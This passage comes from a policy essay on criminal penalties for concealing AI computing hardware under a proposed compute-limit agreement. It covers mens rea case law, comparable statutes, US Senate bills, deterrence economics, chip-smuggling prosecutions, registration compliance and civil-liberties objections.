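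*Staples v. United States* (1994) dealt with a mistake about the object itself. Harold Staples owned a rifle that had been altered so it could fire automatically, which made it a machine gun under the registration law. He claimed it had never fired automatically while he had it. The Court ruled, seven to two, that prosecutors had to prove he knew about the features that brought the rifle under the law. Many Americans own guns lawfully, and the Court doubted that Congress meant to expose them to ten years in prison for such a mistake.

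Applied to chips, *Staples* would protect a laboratory whose supplier had installed a faster model than the one on the invoice. It would be less help to a laboratory that knew it had eight Blackwell chips but had never worked out that they count as 18 H100-equivalents. That laboratory's mistake would be about how chips are counted under the law, and courts don't usually excuse mistakes of law unless the statute requires wilfulness.

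The case closest to splitting a cluster to stay below the threshold is *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. When he learned that the casino had to report any cash payment above $10,000, he bought cashier's cheques at several banks, each for less than that amount. He clearly meant to avoid the reports, but the statute applied only to wilful violations, and five of the nine justices held that prosecutors also had to prove he knew that breaking up the transactions was itself a crime. Congress removed that requirement later that year, so prosecutors now need to prove only that the defendant meant to evade a report.

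A declaration law could start with the amended version. A university that keeps 12 H100s on each of two campuses because neither has enough electricity for 24 would not be guilty of splitting. A company whose employees discussed by email how to stay under the limit would be guilty, even if nobody there knew that splitting was an offence.

Governments can also make it easier to prove that an owner knew of the duty to declare. If sellers had to attach a notice of the duty to every invoice, few buyers of new chips could rely on *Lambert*. Quarterly nil returns, like those in the proposed Commerce Department rule, would also make that defence harder for owners just below the threshold. Knowledge would still be hard to prove for second-hand buyers, since a private seller might lose the notice or never have received one.

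### What comparable laws impose

The table compares maximum penalties for individuals under four bodies of American law. Where a statute sets a lower fine than the general federal law on fines allows, the table uses the higher amount.

| Law and conduct | Mental element | Longest prison term | Highest criminal fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls: breaking the rules, including those on reports and false statements (50 U.S.C. 4819) | Wilfulness | 20 years | $1 million |
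| Chemical weapons: refusing to file a report or blocking an inspection | Wilfulness | 1 year | $100,000 |
| Chemical weapons: making or possessing one | Knowledge | Life, or a death sentence if someone dies | $250,000 |
| Firearms: possessing an unregistered machine gun or grenade | Knowledge of the weapon's features | 10 years | $250,000 |
| Nuclear: handling plutonium or enriched uranium, or running a reactor, without a licence | Wilfulness | 10 years, or life if the aim is to harm the United States or help a foreign state | $250,000 |
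| Nuclear: making or acquiring an atomic weapon | Knowledge | Life, with a minimum of 25 years | $2 million |

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act draws the sharpest distinction between reporting offences and weapons offences. A chemical company that refuses to file a report commits a misdemeanour, while someone who makes a chemical weapon can be imprisoned for life. The company can also face a civil fine, which the 1998 Act capped at $5,000 for a reporting violation and $25,000 for obstructing an inspection, before adjustments for inflation.

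US firearms law makes failure to register a weapon such as a machine gun or grenade a serious crime in itself, so prosecutors don't have to show that the owner planned to use it against anyone. Congress required registration to keep such weapons out of most people's hands.

Chemical plants seem a better comparison for AI chips than unregistered grenades, because their equipment has many lawful uses and inspectors visit mainly to check that nobody has diverted it. But a hidden chemical plant has to produce something that investigators can find and test, while a hidden cluster can produce a file that its owner can copy and move in minutes. Prosecutors might never be able to prove the prohibited training, and concealing the chips could be the only crime they could take to court. That is a reason to punish deliberate concealment with more than a year in prison, but not to treat a late declaration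 like possession of an unregistered grenade.

Export law has the highest penalties for breaches of reporting rules, although its criminal provisions apply only to wilful conduct. For other violations, the government can impose a civil fine without proving what the exporter knew. The statutory maximum is the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. An unlicensed shipment of 1,000 H100s could therefore lead to a fine of $62 million, even if it resulted from a clerical error.

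### Earlier Senate bills

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) came closer than any later bill to combining a hardware register with criminal law. Mitt Romney, a Republican senator, introduced it at the end of 2024 with four Republican, Democratic and independent colleagues. It would have required owners of "covered data centers" to report their names and the centers' locations. The threshold was the same as in Executive Order 14110, about 101,000 H100s. Chip sellers and cloud providers would have had to identify their foreign customers.

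Under S. 5616, an owner who failed to report a data centre, deliberately or not, would have faced a civil fine of up to $1 million a day but no criminal penalty. The Attorney General could also have asked a court to order compliance. The bill reserved prison terms of up to ten years for people who knowingly deployed a model that officials had prohibited.

A flat daily maximum is too low for a large data centre and too high for a small laboratory. The chips in a data centre at the threshold would cost about $3.2 billion, so a fine of $1 million a day would take nearly nine years to match their price. The same fine would exceed the value of a laboratory's 24 H100s on the first day. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (S. 2938) sets a minimum fine instead. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation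 Act of 2025*, and the fine is at least $1 million a day, according to Congress Docket's summary. A minimum that high would leave officials little room to treat an honest mistake leniently.

Senator Josh Hawley's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (S. 321) would ban importing AI technology from China and exporting it there, but would not require anyone to declare hardware. Wilful violations would carry the criminal penalties of export law, up to 20 years in prison. The bill's definition of technology includes memory and hard drives made or adapted for AI. Because the ban is so wide, the wilfulness requirement would be ordinary traders' main protection against prison.

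Under the Hawley bill, an American company that intentionally carried out AI research in China, or with a Chinese university, could be fined up to $100 million, and an individual up to $1 million. The offence would carry no prison term, but the bill would add it to the list of aggravated felonies in immigration law, so a permanent resident of the United States who was fined might also face deportation.

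### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most publicized bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026 and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment.

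According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, and the head of the new department would adjust that threshold every year. The 10^25 threshold is ten times MIRI's limit for new training runs. During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one they had not yet released.

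The prison term of up to 20 years would apply to certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly violate the law, according to Tom's Guide. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry, The Standard reports. On these accounts, junior engineers would be more likely to be banned than imprisoned. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit assets connected with the violation, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

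The ban's sponsors chose recklessness, which is easier to prove than knowledge, partly because nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before training it. A developer could almost always deny knowing that a project would produce superintelligence. The definition adds to the uncertainty. The one-page summary by Sanders and Casar covers systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The sponsors' press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, sets a higher bar for performance, referring to systems that exceed humans across most domains. Hardware owners, by contrast, can count their chips, so a declaration law could require knowledge for its criminal offences and still be enforceable.

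Both documents compare the 20-year maximum to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but the comparison is loose. Someone who makes an atomic weapon in the United States faces 25 years to life. Twenty years is the maximum for a different crime, helping a foreign terrorist power's weapons programme, and for violating export law. Export law is probably the closer parallel because, like the declaration rules, it deals with technology that companies sell for ordinary purposes.

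Neither the summary nor the release mentions a duty to declare chips, and the press reports describe none. The bill sets long sentences for developers but does not appear to require anyone to reveal the hardware that would expose an illegal run. Sanders put his reporting rules for data centres in a separate bill, S. 4214, which collects information about the hardware but does not punish owners who withhold it.

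All of these bills have expired or soon will, because a bill that has not become law expires when the Congress ends. Romney introduced S. 5616 on 19 December 2024, 15 days before that Congress ended on 3 January 2025. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The Sanders, Casar and Hawley bills will then expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them under new numbers and start over in committee.

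Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats will control both chambers in January. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the House bill's original backers, wants her party to take up the ban on the first day. President Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He could veto a new version, and Congress would need two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to override him.

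### What a treaty could ask of national law

The MIRI agreement that Scher and colleagues outline relies on national law to reach private owners and would use "legal prohibitions" to stop dangerous research. The enforcement tools in the outline are mostly forms of international pressure, such as sanctions and visa bans, with disruption of a dangerous project as a last resort. The outline does not propose a sentence for a company that hides its hardware.

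Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to criminalize the activities that the convention forbids, but lets each country set the length of the sentence. If an agreement on AI chips copied this clause, the owner of an undeclared cluster might risk one year in prison in one country and 20 in another.

Differences between members' penalties would matter when a suspect crossed a border. Countries generally extradite people only for conduct that is a crime in both, and many extradition treaties also require that the offence carry a possible sentence of at least a year, or more than a year, in both countries. If one member punished concealment only with fines, it could become a refuge for people who had hidden chips elsewhere. Negotiators could prevent this by agreeing that the maximum sentence for deliberate concealment must be at least, perhaps, two years in every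 member country, without harmonising everything else.

### A graded scheme

These precedents suggest a scale of penalties from a letter to a long prison sentence. The amounts below are illustrative. Whether severe sentences deter anyone is a separate question.

| Conduct | Response |
|---|---|
| An honest error, or a delay too short for a prohibited run | A written notice and 30 days to put it right |
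| A longer delay, or an error that continues after the notice | A civil fine of $10 per H100-equivalent per day |
| Knowingly failing to declare, lying on the form, splitting a holding to avoid the duty, or obstructing inspectors | Up to two years in prison, a criminal fine and forfeiture of the chips |
| Any of these in order to carry out prohibited training | Up to ten years in prison |

**A laboratory that miscounts.** A university laboratory owns 16 H100s, exactly MIRI's limit, and files no declaration. It has forgotten four A100s, Nvidia's previous generation, in a storeroom. Each counts as about 0.3 H100-equivalents, so the true total is about 17.3. The authority notices the old chips in a seller's records and writes to the university.

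The laboratory has technically failed to declare a covered cluster, but it did not know the facts that made the cluster covered, and under *Staples* that would normally defeat a criminal charge. The danger is also slight, since the chips would need more than four years to reach 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The laboratory files within 30 days and pays nothing. If it ignored the letter, it would lose its defence, because it would then know those facts.

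For example, a start-up with 1,000 H100s declares them 45 days late because its finance department overlooked the new rule. Nobody had contacted the firm before it declared. It could have carried out a prohibited run in that time, so it pays the civil fine for all 45 days. At $10 per chip per day, the fine is $450,000, or about 1.5% of what the chips cost.

The penalty for the same 45 days would be very different under other rules. A daily maximum like the one in S. 5616 would permit a fine of $45 million, more than the chips are worth. H.R. 9183 would impose no penalty, because six months had not passed. Inspectors would also want the firm's logs for those 45 days, to see what the chips had been doing. If the logs showed that managers knew the deadline and let it pass to finish a banned training run, the case would move from the civil fine to the top of the penalty scale.

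Four people could hide a cluster by buying 96 H100s through three shell companies, for about $3 million, and putting 16 in each of six rented units. No single site would exceed the limit. They could then connect the sites over the internet to train one model. At 40% utilisation, and ignoring the efficiency lost by training across sites, the chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in ten months.

Inspectors find the network after two months. By then the training run has used about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of the banned amount but 20 times the level at which MIRI would require approval. The four organisers have failed to declare a covered cluster, split a holding to avoid the duty, trained without approval and attempted a prohibited run, so they face up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors still have to prove that the six sites worked together. The shell companies help to show purpose, but the best evidence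 would be the training software and records of the traffic between the units. If the law counted all the chips under common control, purchase records might be enough to prove the failure to declare.

The landlords have committed no offence unless they knew what their tenants were doing or deliberately avoided finding out. A technician who maintained one site and believed the machines were rendering films is not guilty either. A second technician, who installed the training software at all six sites and knew why the group had separated them, could be charged along with the organisers. If she had reported the project in its first week, she would have been the prosecution's best witness, and the statute should allow prosecutors to drop the case against someone who reports that early.

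## Whether criminal penalties would secure compliance

The organisers of a hidden cluster might face ten years in prison, but the threat can deter them only if they think someone will find the chips. *Crime and Punishment*, by the economist Gary Becker (1974, first published in 1968), gives the standard account of how offenders weigh risk against reward. In his model, people break the law when they expect to do better that way than by spending their time and money on something else. Offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else and differ only in what they stand to gain and lose.

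### The violator's calculation

Becker writes the expected value of an offence as

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the gain, f is the punishment converted into money and p is the probability of conviction. U stands for how much the offender values a given sum. For someone who is indifferent to risk, the formula reduces to Y − pf, so the offence pays whenever the gain exceeds the probability of punishment times its size.

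Suppose a firm expects a hidden cluster to bring in $1 billion more than it could earn lawfully, and could pay at most $5 billion before going bankrupt.

| Chance of punishment | Fine that cancels the gain | Most the firm can expect to lose | Does hiding the cluster pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $20 billion | $250 million | Yes |
| 20% | $5 billion | $1 billion | It breaks even |
| 50% | $2 billion | $2.5 billion | Not if the fine exceeds $2 billion |

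If the chance of punishment were 5%, a fine that took everything the firm had would still leave it an expected profit of $750 million. A fine can deter a firm like this only if the chance of punishment is greater than the gain divided by what the firm can pay, which here is one in five. In its estimate of chip smuggling, Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of diversion is discovered. That rate would be just high enough to deter the firm if every discovery led to the full fine.

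A developer's expected gain is the least certain number in the deterrence calculation. If a developer believed that superintelligence would be worth $1 trillion, the fine would have to be $2 trillion to deter them, even with a 50% chance of punishment. No company could pay that, and a developer who expected the project to overturn the existing order might not worry much about prison either.

### When a fine is not enough

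Becker prefers fines to prison wherever fines are feasible, because a fine transfers money from the offender to everyone else, while prison uses up guards, buildings and the prisoner's time. Polinsky and Shavell, in *Optimal use of fines and imprisonment*, note his result that the best fine for a risk-neutral offender equals the offender's entire wealth. On this view, prison is economically justified only once a fine has taken all the offender's wealth.

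Fines do little to deter a shell company, because it can lose no more than it owns. If its only assets are 1,000 H100s, worth about $31 million, no fine could deter it from pursuing a gain of $1 billion, 32 times its assets, even if detection were certain. A prosecutor can still charge the people behind the company personally, even if they have moved the profits elsewhere.

A common objection to fines is that rich companies treat them as a price. Becker replies that every punishment is a price, and that six months in jail can be the price of stealing a car. He doesn't mind if some offenders pay and carry on, because a fine equal to the harm compensates everyone else. This argument is reasonable for a late declaration. But people who support a halt to superintelligence believe that a prohibited training run could lead to human extinction, and no fine could compensate for that. Becker also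 accepts that fines alone are inadequate when the harm exceeds the offender's resources.

The threat of prison also affects employees, who might otherwise expect the company to pay any fine. Suppose a secret project needs 100 people who know its purpose, and each would want $5 million to accept two years in prison. If they put the risk of prison at 5%, each would ask for an extra $250,000, or $25 million in total, which the firm could easily pay out of $1 billion. At 50%, the total would be $250 million. Some people would refuse at any price, and each refusal would leave the firm with another potential witness. Those who accepted would have a personal reason to keep quiet, unless the law protected people who reported early.

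Two years in prison at a 50% risk and 20 years at a 5% risk both amount to an expected sentence of one year. In Becker's model, offenders who like taking risks respond more to a higher probability of punishment, while those who dislike risk respond more to a harsher one. A government might prefer the 20-year version because enacting long sentences costs less than employing inspectors, but Becker also mentions that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict if the punishment is very severe, which would reduce the probability further.

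### Certainty and severity

Research on ordinary crime gives much stronger support to raising the probability. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, a 2017 review, concludes that the certainty of being apprehended deters people more than the severity of what follows. He relies on five studies of imprisonment that he considers convincing, three of which found no deterrent effect:

- In Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors sought much longer sentences for gun crimes by people with felony records. Compared with similar cities, the policy had no apparent effect on gun homicides.
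- In Florida, offending hardly fell when young people turned 18 and became subject to the adult courts.
- In a national survey, young men thought their risk of jail for car theft rose by about five percentage points at the age of majority, but there was no convincing sign that they changed their behaviour.
- In California, people with two "strikes" faced at least 25 years in prison for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of a similar group with one strike, but the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.
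- In a randomised trial, the threat of a short and nearly certain stay in jail persuaded many people to pay overdue fines.

Nagin infers that the first increments of punishment matter and that lengthening an already long sentence achieves little. For hidden chips, this favours a credible two-year term over a 20-year maximum that few offenders expect to face. It does not favour abolishing the penalty, because people in the fines trial paid to avoid a real prospect of jail.

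The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, gives policymakers the same advice in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016). The agency drew on an earlier review by Nagin, so this is not independent confirmation.

The evidence on detection comes largely from police patrols, so it applies only partly to hidden chips. In one experiment, police doubled their patrols at crime hot spots, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. After German forces arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robberies rose sharply, but fraud was less affected. Hiding chips is more like fraud than robbery, because patrols do not make it harder.

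Nagin thinks police deter crime mostly through their presence, and less by catching offenders afterwards. For AI hardware, the nearest equivalents to that presence would be a seller who checks the buyer before delivery and an inspector permanently stationed in a data centre. Detectives who arrive a year later would probably deter less, and by then the illegal model might already exist.

### Evidence from companies

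Most of the studies in Nagin's review concern street crime, often by young men. Companies have lawyers, budgets and compliance departments, so they might respond to penalties more rationally. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 265 studies. Punitive sanctions tended to reduce offending, but few of the effects were statistically significant, and some measures were associated with more offending. CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a summary for the US Justice Department, covers only effects on whole companies and reports that punitive sanctions made no significant difference across ten studies from the review.

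These results are weaker evidence against punishment than they appear. Simpson and colleagues point out that corporate offenders generally face a low risk of detection and mild penalties, with fines often smaller than the harm done. The studies therefore cannot show how a high risk of prison would affect compliance. But they are not good evidence for punishment either, because the less rigorous studies tended to find the larger deterrent effects.

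A later analysis, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey et al., 2016), is more encouraging about combinations of measures. It pooled 58 studies and found that using several measures together consistently reduced offending. Among single measures, only regulatory policy, which includes inspections, had a significant effect on companies, and only in some types of study. According to *In Search of Donald Campbell*, a policy essay about that analysis, more frequent inspections seem particularly important. For a declaration law, this suggests funding inspectors before lengthening sentences.

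### The chip-smuggling prosecutions

American export controls are the most direct test so far, because people who move AI chips illegally face up to 20 years in prison. The Justice Department has brought several large cases since late 2025.

| Case | Hardware | Main charges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s | Smuggling and unlawful exports | One man confessed, and officials announced two more arrests in December 2025 |
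| Super Micro servers, New York | About $2.5 billion of servers | Conspiracy to break export controls, to smuggle and to defraud the United States | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea and one fugitive |
| Earthmade Computer, California | More than $300 million of servers | Conspiracy to break export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money | The owner was arrested in October 2026 |

The Texas case involved $160 million worth of AI chips, a sum that would buy about 5,000 H100s at the 2025 price. Alan Hao Hsu confessed to smuggling chips through his company, Hao Global, according to TechRadar's *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips*. Members of the smuggling network allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN".

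The New York case is much larger. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought the servers and sent them to China in unmarked boxes. At least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. To satisfy a Commerce Department inspector, the smugglers allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers and used a hair dryer to transfer the serial-number stickers.

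The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Ting-Wei Sun, a broker, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to the three conspiracies and to conspiring to obstruct justice. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro, denies the charges and was due to stand trial on 2 November. The third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, is still missing. Super Micro is not a defendant and denies knowing about the scheme.

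Earthmade's owner, Greg Lui, allegedly shipped servers through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that the alleged buyers included the Chinese government, and that Taiwan indicted nine people over exports of newer Nvidia chips in September 2026.

Actual sentences can be far below the maximum. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips. One sentence does not show what is typical, but an experienced smuggler would give it more weight than the statutory maximum of 20 years.

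Punishment has also been slow. The scheme in New York allegedly began in October 2023, and Sun's sentencing is set for September 2027, almost four years later. A thousand hidden H100s could finish a banned training run in about a month. Prosecution that slow might deter future offenders, but inspectors would have to stop a training run in progress.

Nobody has shown whether these cases reduced smuggling. The Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper in December 2025, on the same day that President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China, according to The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026). Any later fall in smuggling might therefore reflect the prospect of legal supplies. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped H200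 shipments. The main estimates of smuggled volume also end in 2025, before most of the prosecutions.

The timing of the dummy servers suggests that enforcement can change how people offend without making them stop. Sun allegedly helped to stage the servers in December 2025, the month of the Gatekeeper announcement. The conspirators had more reason to fear inspections by then, and they allegedly responded by deceiving an inspector.

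### When ordinary owners had to register

Most owners of small clusters would resemble people who bought something legally and later learned that they had to register it, rather than smugglers, who know they are breaking the law. Gun registers give some idea of how such people behave, although nobody knows exactly how many guns went unregistered.

New York required owners of newly restricted "assault weapons" to register them by April 2014, and made knowing failure to do so a misdemeanour. According to state figures released in 2015, owners had registered 44,485 weapons. The firearms industry estimated that the state had about a million weapons subject to the requirement, which would mean owners had registered about 4%. The industry opposed the law, but even if its estimate was five times too high, owners would have registered less than a quarter.

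In Connecticut, where owners of unregistered weapons risked a felony conviction under a similar law, police had received about 50,000 registration applications by the end of 2013. Estimates of the weapons still unregistered ranged from just over 50,000 to 350,000, so compliance was between about 12% and 50%.

Canada's register of ordinary rifles and shotguns listed about 7 million guns when Parliament abolished it in 2012. In 2001, officials estimated that civilians owned just under 8 million guns of all kinds, which implies that most owners complied. Some critics believed there were well over 10 million. Canadians had years to register their guns, with repeated amnesties. They also needed a licence to own a gun, so the police already knew who many of the owners were.

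Cryptocurrency mining equipment is physically closer to AI hardware. Since November 2024, Russian companies and sole traders that mine cryptocurrency have had to join a register kept by the tax service. Individuals don't have to register if they use no more than 6,000 kilowatt-hours a month, about as much as six H100s running continuously. In mid-2025 a deputy finance minister said that only about 30% of miners had registered. That percentage relies on a guess at the number of unregistered miners, and it dates from before the Justice Ministry proposed criminal penalties at the end of the year. It reflects compliance with a weakly enforced duty to register and doesn't show how much the threat of prison would add.

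Unlike all these goods, AI hardware belongs mostly to a few large companies. The five that owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 could hardly hide their data centres or claim not to have heard of the law. If they declared everything and the other owners declared only 30% of their capacity, matching the Russian figure, the register would cover about 80% of the world's capacity. But some 4 million H100-equivalents would remain undeclared, enough for 250,000 clusters at MIRI's threshold.

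Small holders of AI chips, like gun owners, can buy second-hand equipment without leaving much of a record, and they may distrust the authority that keeps the list. Gun owners who registered in New York and Connecticut could keep their weapons at home, but the MIRI draft would require owners of covered clusters to move them into monitored facilities, which gives them a stronger reason not to declare. On the other hand, most small holders have their chips for a business or university, where an accountant or insurer might insist on a declaration.

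### Silence and caution

Severe penalties can discourage a late owner from coming forward. Suppose a laboratory with 24 H100s has missed the deadline, would lose $300,000 if the authority found out, and thinks there is a 5% chance of being caught. Staying silent has an expected cost of $15,000. The illustrative civil fine of $10 per H100-equivalent per day adds up to $240 a day for this laboratory, so after 62 days declaring costs more than staying silent.

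Capping the fine for anyone who comes forward late would encourage declarations. If the fine stopped growing after 30 days, the laboratory would owe $7,200 and would always save money by declaring. The director must also be sure that declaring won't lead to a prosecution, or fear of prison will outweigh any saving on the fine. An amnesty gives that assurance for a limited time. A permanent rule that treats people who come forward as late filers would give the same assurance to those who miss the amnesty, but it would also make a short delay less risky.

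Giving every offence the same sentence would also weaken deterrence against the more serious ones. If hiding 24 chips carried the same ten-year sentence as using them for a banned training run, an owner who had already hidden them would not risk a longer sentence by starting the run. This is a reason to reserve long sentences for the training itself.

The threat of prosecution would lead some people to give up lawful work. A university lawyer who reads about ten-year sentences may tell a laboratory to stop at 12 H100s in case somebody has miscounted, or to rent computing power instead. Renting would do little harm, since the chips would sit in a declared data centre. Abandoning the project would be a real loss, and it would not appear in compliance statistics. The risk is greatest where the definitions are vague, because even a small fear of prosecution can outweigh what a researcher gains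 from a lawful project, which is usually much less than a criminal expects from an illegal one.

### Moving abroad

People with more at stake might leave for a country outside the agreement. The MIRI Technical Governance Team treats this as a serious threat in an online post about non-member states. Few people can advance the most capable AI, so a state that attracted even a few of them would gain disproportionately. Companies in such states could also undercut competitors that had to pay for compliance, which would give those competitors a reason to lobby their own governments against joining.

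MIRI's reply relies partly on extending criminal law across borders. Member states would forbid their citizens and companies to fund, host, teach or equip banned research anywhere in the world. A researcher who moved abroad would still risk arrest, and governments would discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to states that pursued superintelligence. MIRI would also offer former AI developers paid jobs in safer research, so that other countries would have to spend more to recruit them.

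The reply also proposes that members deny chips and chip-making equipment to states outside the agreement, whose existing hardware would wear out. Members could ban imports of AI services from those states, impose sanctions and, in extreme cases, sabotage or seize the hardware of a prohibited project. States that joined would get access to the coalition's computing clusters and financial help with monitoring.

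The threat of arrest would deter only people who wanted to come home or travel through a member state, since a country that had recruited them would have no reason to hand them over. Withholding chips is a stronger measure against the largest projects, which need tens of thousands of chips that no amount of talent can replace. It is much less effective at the scale MIRI wants to ban, because a state would need only about 1,000 H100s for a banned run, and smugglers have already moved far more than that past American controls. MIRI accepts that a pause cannot eliminate the risk unless every country takes part.

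### Alternatives to prosecution

Governments can discourage concealment without prison sentences. The alternatives work on different kinds of offenders, and some also make punishment more likely.

| Measure | Works best against | Works poorly against |
|---|---|---|
| Civil fines | Solvent companies that file late or make mistakes | Shell companies |
| Forfeiture of the chips | Small groups whose main asset is the hardware | Owners who have already copied the trained model |
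| Loss of chip supply | Companies that need new chips every year | Owners who already have enough |
| Withdrawal of a licence | Cloud providers and data centre operators | Secret operators, who never had one |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | Projects with many staff | A few people who trust each other |

Civil cases need less proof than criminal ones. Suppose investigators find half of all hidden clusters and can prove 40% of those cases beyond reasonable doubt. The chance of punishment is 20%, so a fine would have to be $5 billion to cancel a gain of $1 billion. If investigators could prove 80% of the cases under the lower civil standard, the chance would double to 40% and the necessary fine would fall to $2.5 billion.

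Whistleblower rewards raise the chance of detection. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. Under a similar scheme for chips, an employee who reported a large company could become rich. The scheme would need public money for cases against shell companies, which might be unable to pay. Officials would also have to guard against false reports by competitors or resentful former staff.

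The United States already punishes companies by cutting off their supply. When the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies in November 2026, it restricted their access to American technology without waiting for a criminal conviction. The criminal inquiry had moved slowly. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. But blacklisting a company does not recover the chips it has already bought, and someone can set up a new company under another name.

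The research on corporate crime supports using several of these measures together. An authority could begin with a notice, move on to a civil fine, then cut off the owner's supply of chips, and prosecute owners who still refused to comply or had lied from the start. It could take these steps one at a time over several months for a laboratory with 20 H100s, but for an undeclared cluster of 1,000 it would need to secure the chips on the first day and decide on fines and charges afterwards.

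## Rights, state power and the limits of criminal law

Even if severe penalties made every owner comply, the law could still be unjust, and a court could strike it down. A researcher who keeps 24 H100s in a storeroom has injured nobody and may never train a dangerous model. If she knowingly leaves them off the register, a judge could send her to prison for two years under the penalties sketched earlier.

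### Punishing possession

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the best-known liberal limit on punishment, that the state may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. Owning a server harms nobody, and the owner might never decide to train a banned model with it. Andrew Ashworth, a British criminal lawyer, argues in *The Unfairness of Risk-Based Possession Offences* (2011) that many possession offences convict people too early, while they could still choose to do nothing wrong.

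Mill thought the state could act to prevent a crime before it happened. He discussed the sale of poisons, which people buy for innocent purposes as well as for murder. He opposed rules that would make poisons hard to get, but he would have let the state require sellers to record the date, the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. This is very close to a know-your-customer rule. On Mill's reasoning, a duty to report is much easier to justify than a ban.

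The American legal philosopher Douglas Husak sets out conditions for offences of this type in *Overcriminalization* (2008). The risk of harm must be substantial, and the offence must reduce it. The state must also be entitled to punish someone who caused the harm directly, and the offender must be to blame for the risk. A declaration law easily meets the condition about direct harm, because any state may punish mass killing. Someone who hides chips for a banned training run is clearly to blame, but someone who miscounts is not. Whether the risk is substantial depends on the number of chips, since seventeen H100s would need years to reach 10^24 FLOP and a thousand would need about a month.

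Supporters of strict control compare AI chips to explosives, and opponents compare them to printing presses. Explosives can kill bystanders by accident. Chips are much more like presses in this respect, because they can do nothing dangerous until a skilled person uses them to train or run a dangerous model, and nearly all their uses are lawful.

Britain's Unlawful Societies Act of 1799 required anyone who kept a printing press to notify a local official, and anyone who kept one without a certificate risked a £20 penalty. Makers and sellers of presses had to record their customers. Parliament passed the Act because it feared revolutionary societies, and it repealed the rules on presses in 1869. Supporters of a chip register should find this precedent uncomfortable, since the government used nearly the same procedure to try to control political opposition.

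The comparison with printing presses fails if superintelligence could kill everyone, because no book can do that. Whether possession should be a crime therefore depends on evidence about how much hardware is dangerous, and that evidence is much better for a large data centre than for seventeen chips. It also depends on what the offence is. Under a pure declaration law, an owner who files a form commits no crime, and the wrong is deceiving the authority. The MIRI draft goes further and would forbid anyone to keep a covered cluster outside a monitored facility, even after declaring it.

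### Harmless owners above the line

Suppose 20,000 people and organisations own AI hardware above the threshold, and 20 of them intend to carry out a banned training run. The law then burdens 999 harmless owners for every dangerous one. Some harmless owners will fail to declare their hardware, and prosecutors may charge them even though they never planned a banned run.

Legislators accept crude measures in other areas. A driver above the alcohol limit commits an offence even if she gets home safely, because police cannot test every driver's judgement at the roadside and a fixed limit lets people know in advance what is illegal. Scher and colleagues defend compute limits similarly, calling computational resources "an available proxy" for abilities that nobody can predict. But researchers have compared drivers' alcohol levels with crashes, whereas nobody has comparable data linking chips to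 catastrophes. By the time such data existed, it might be too late to use them.

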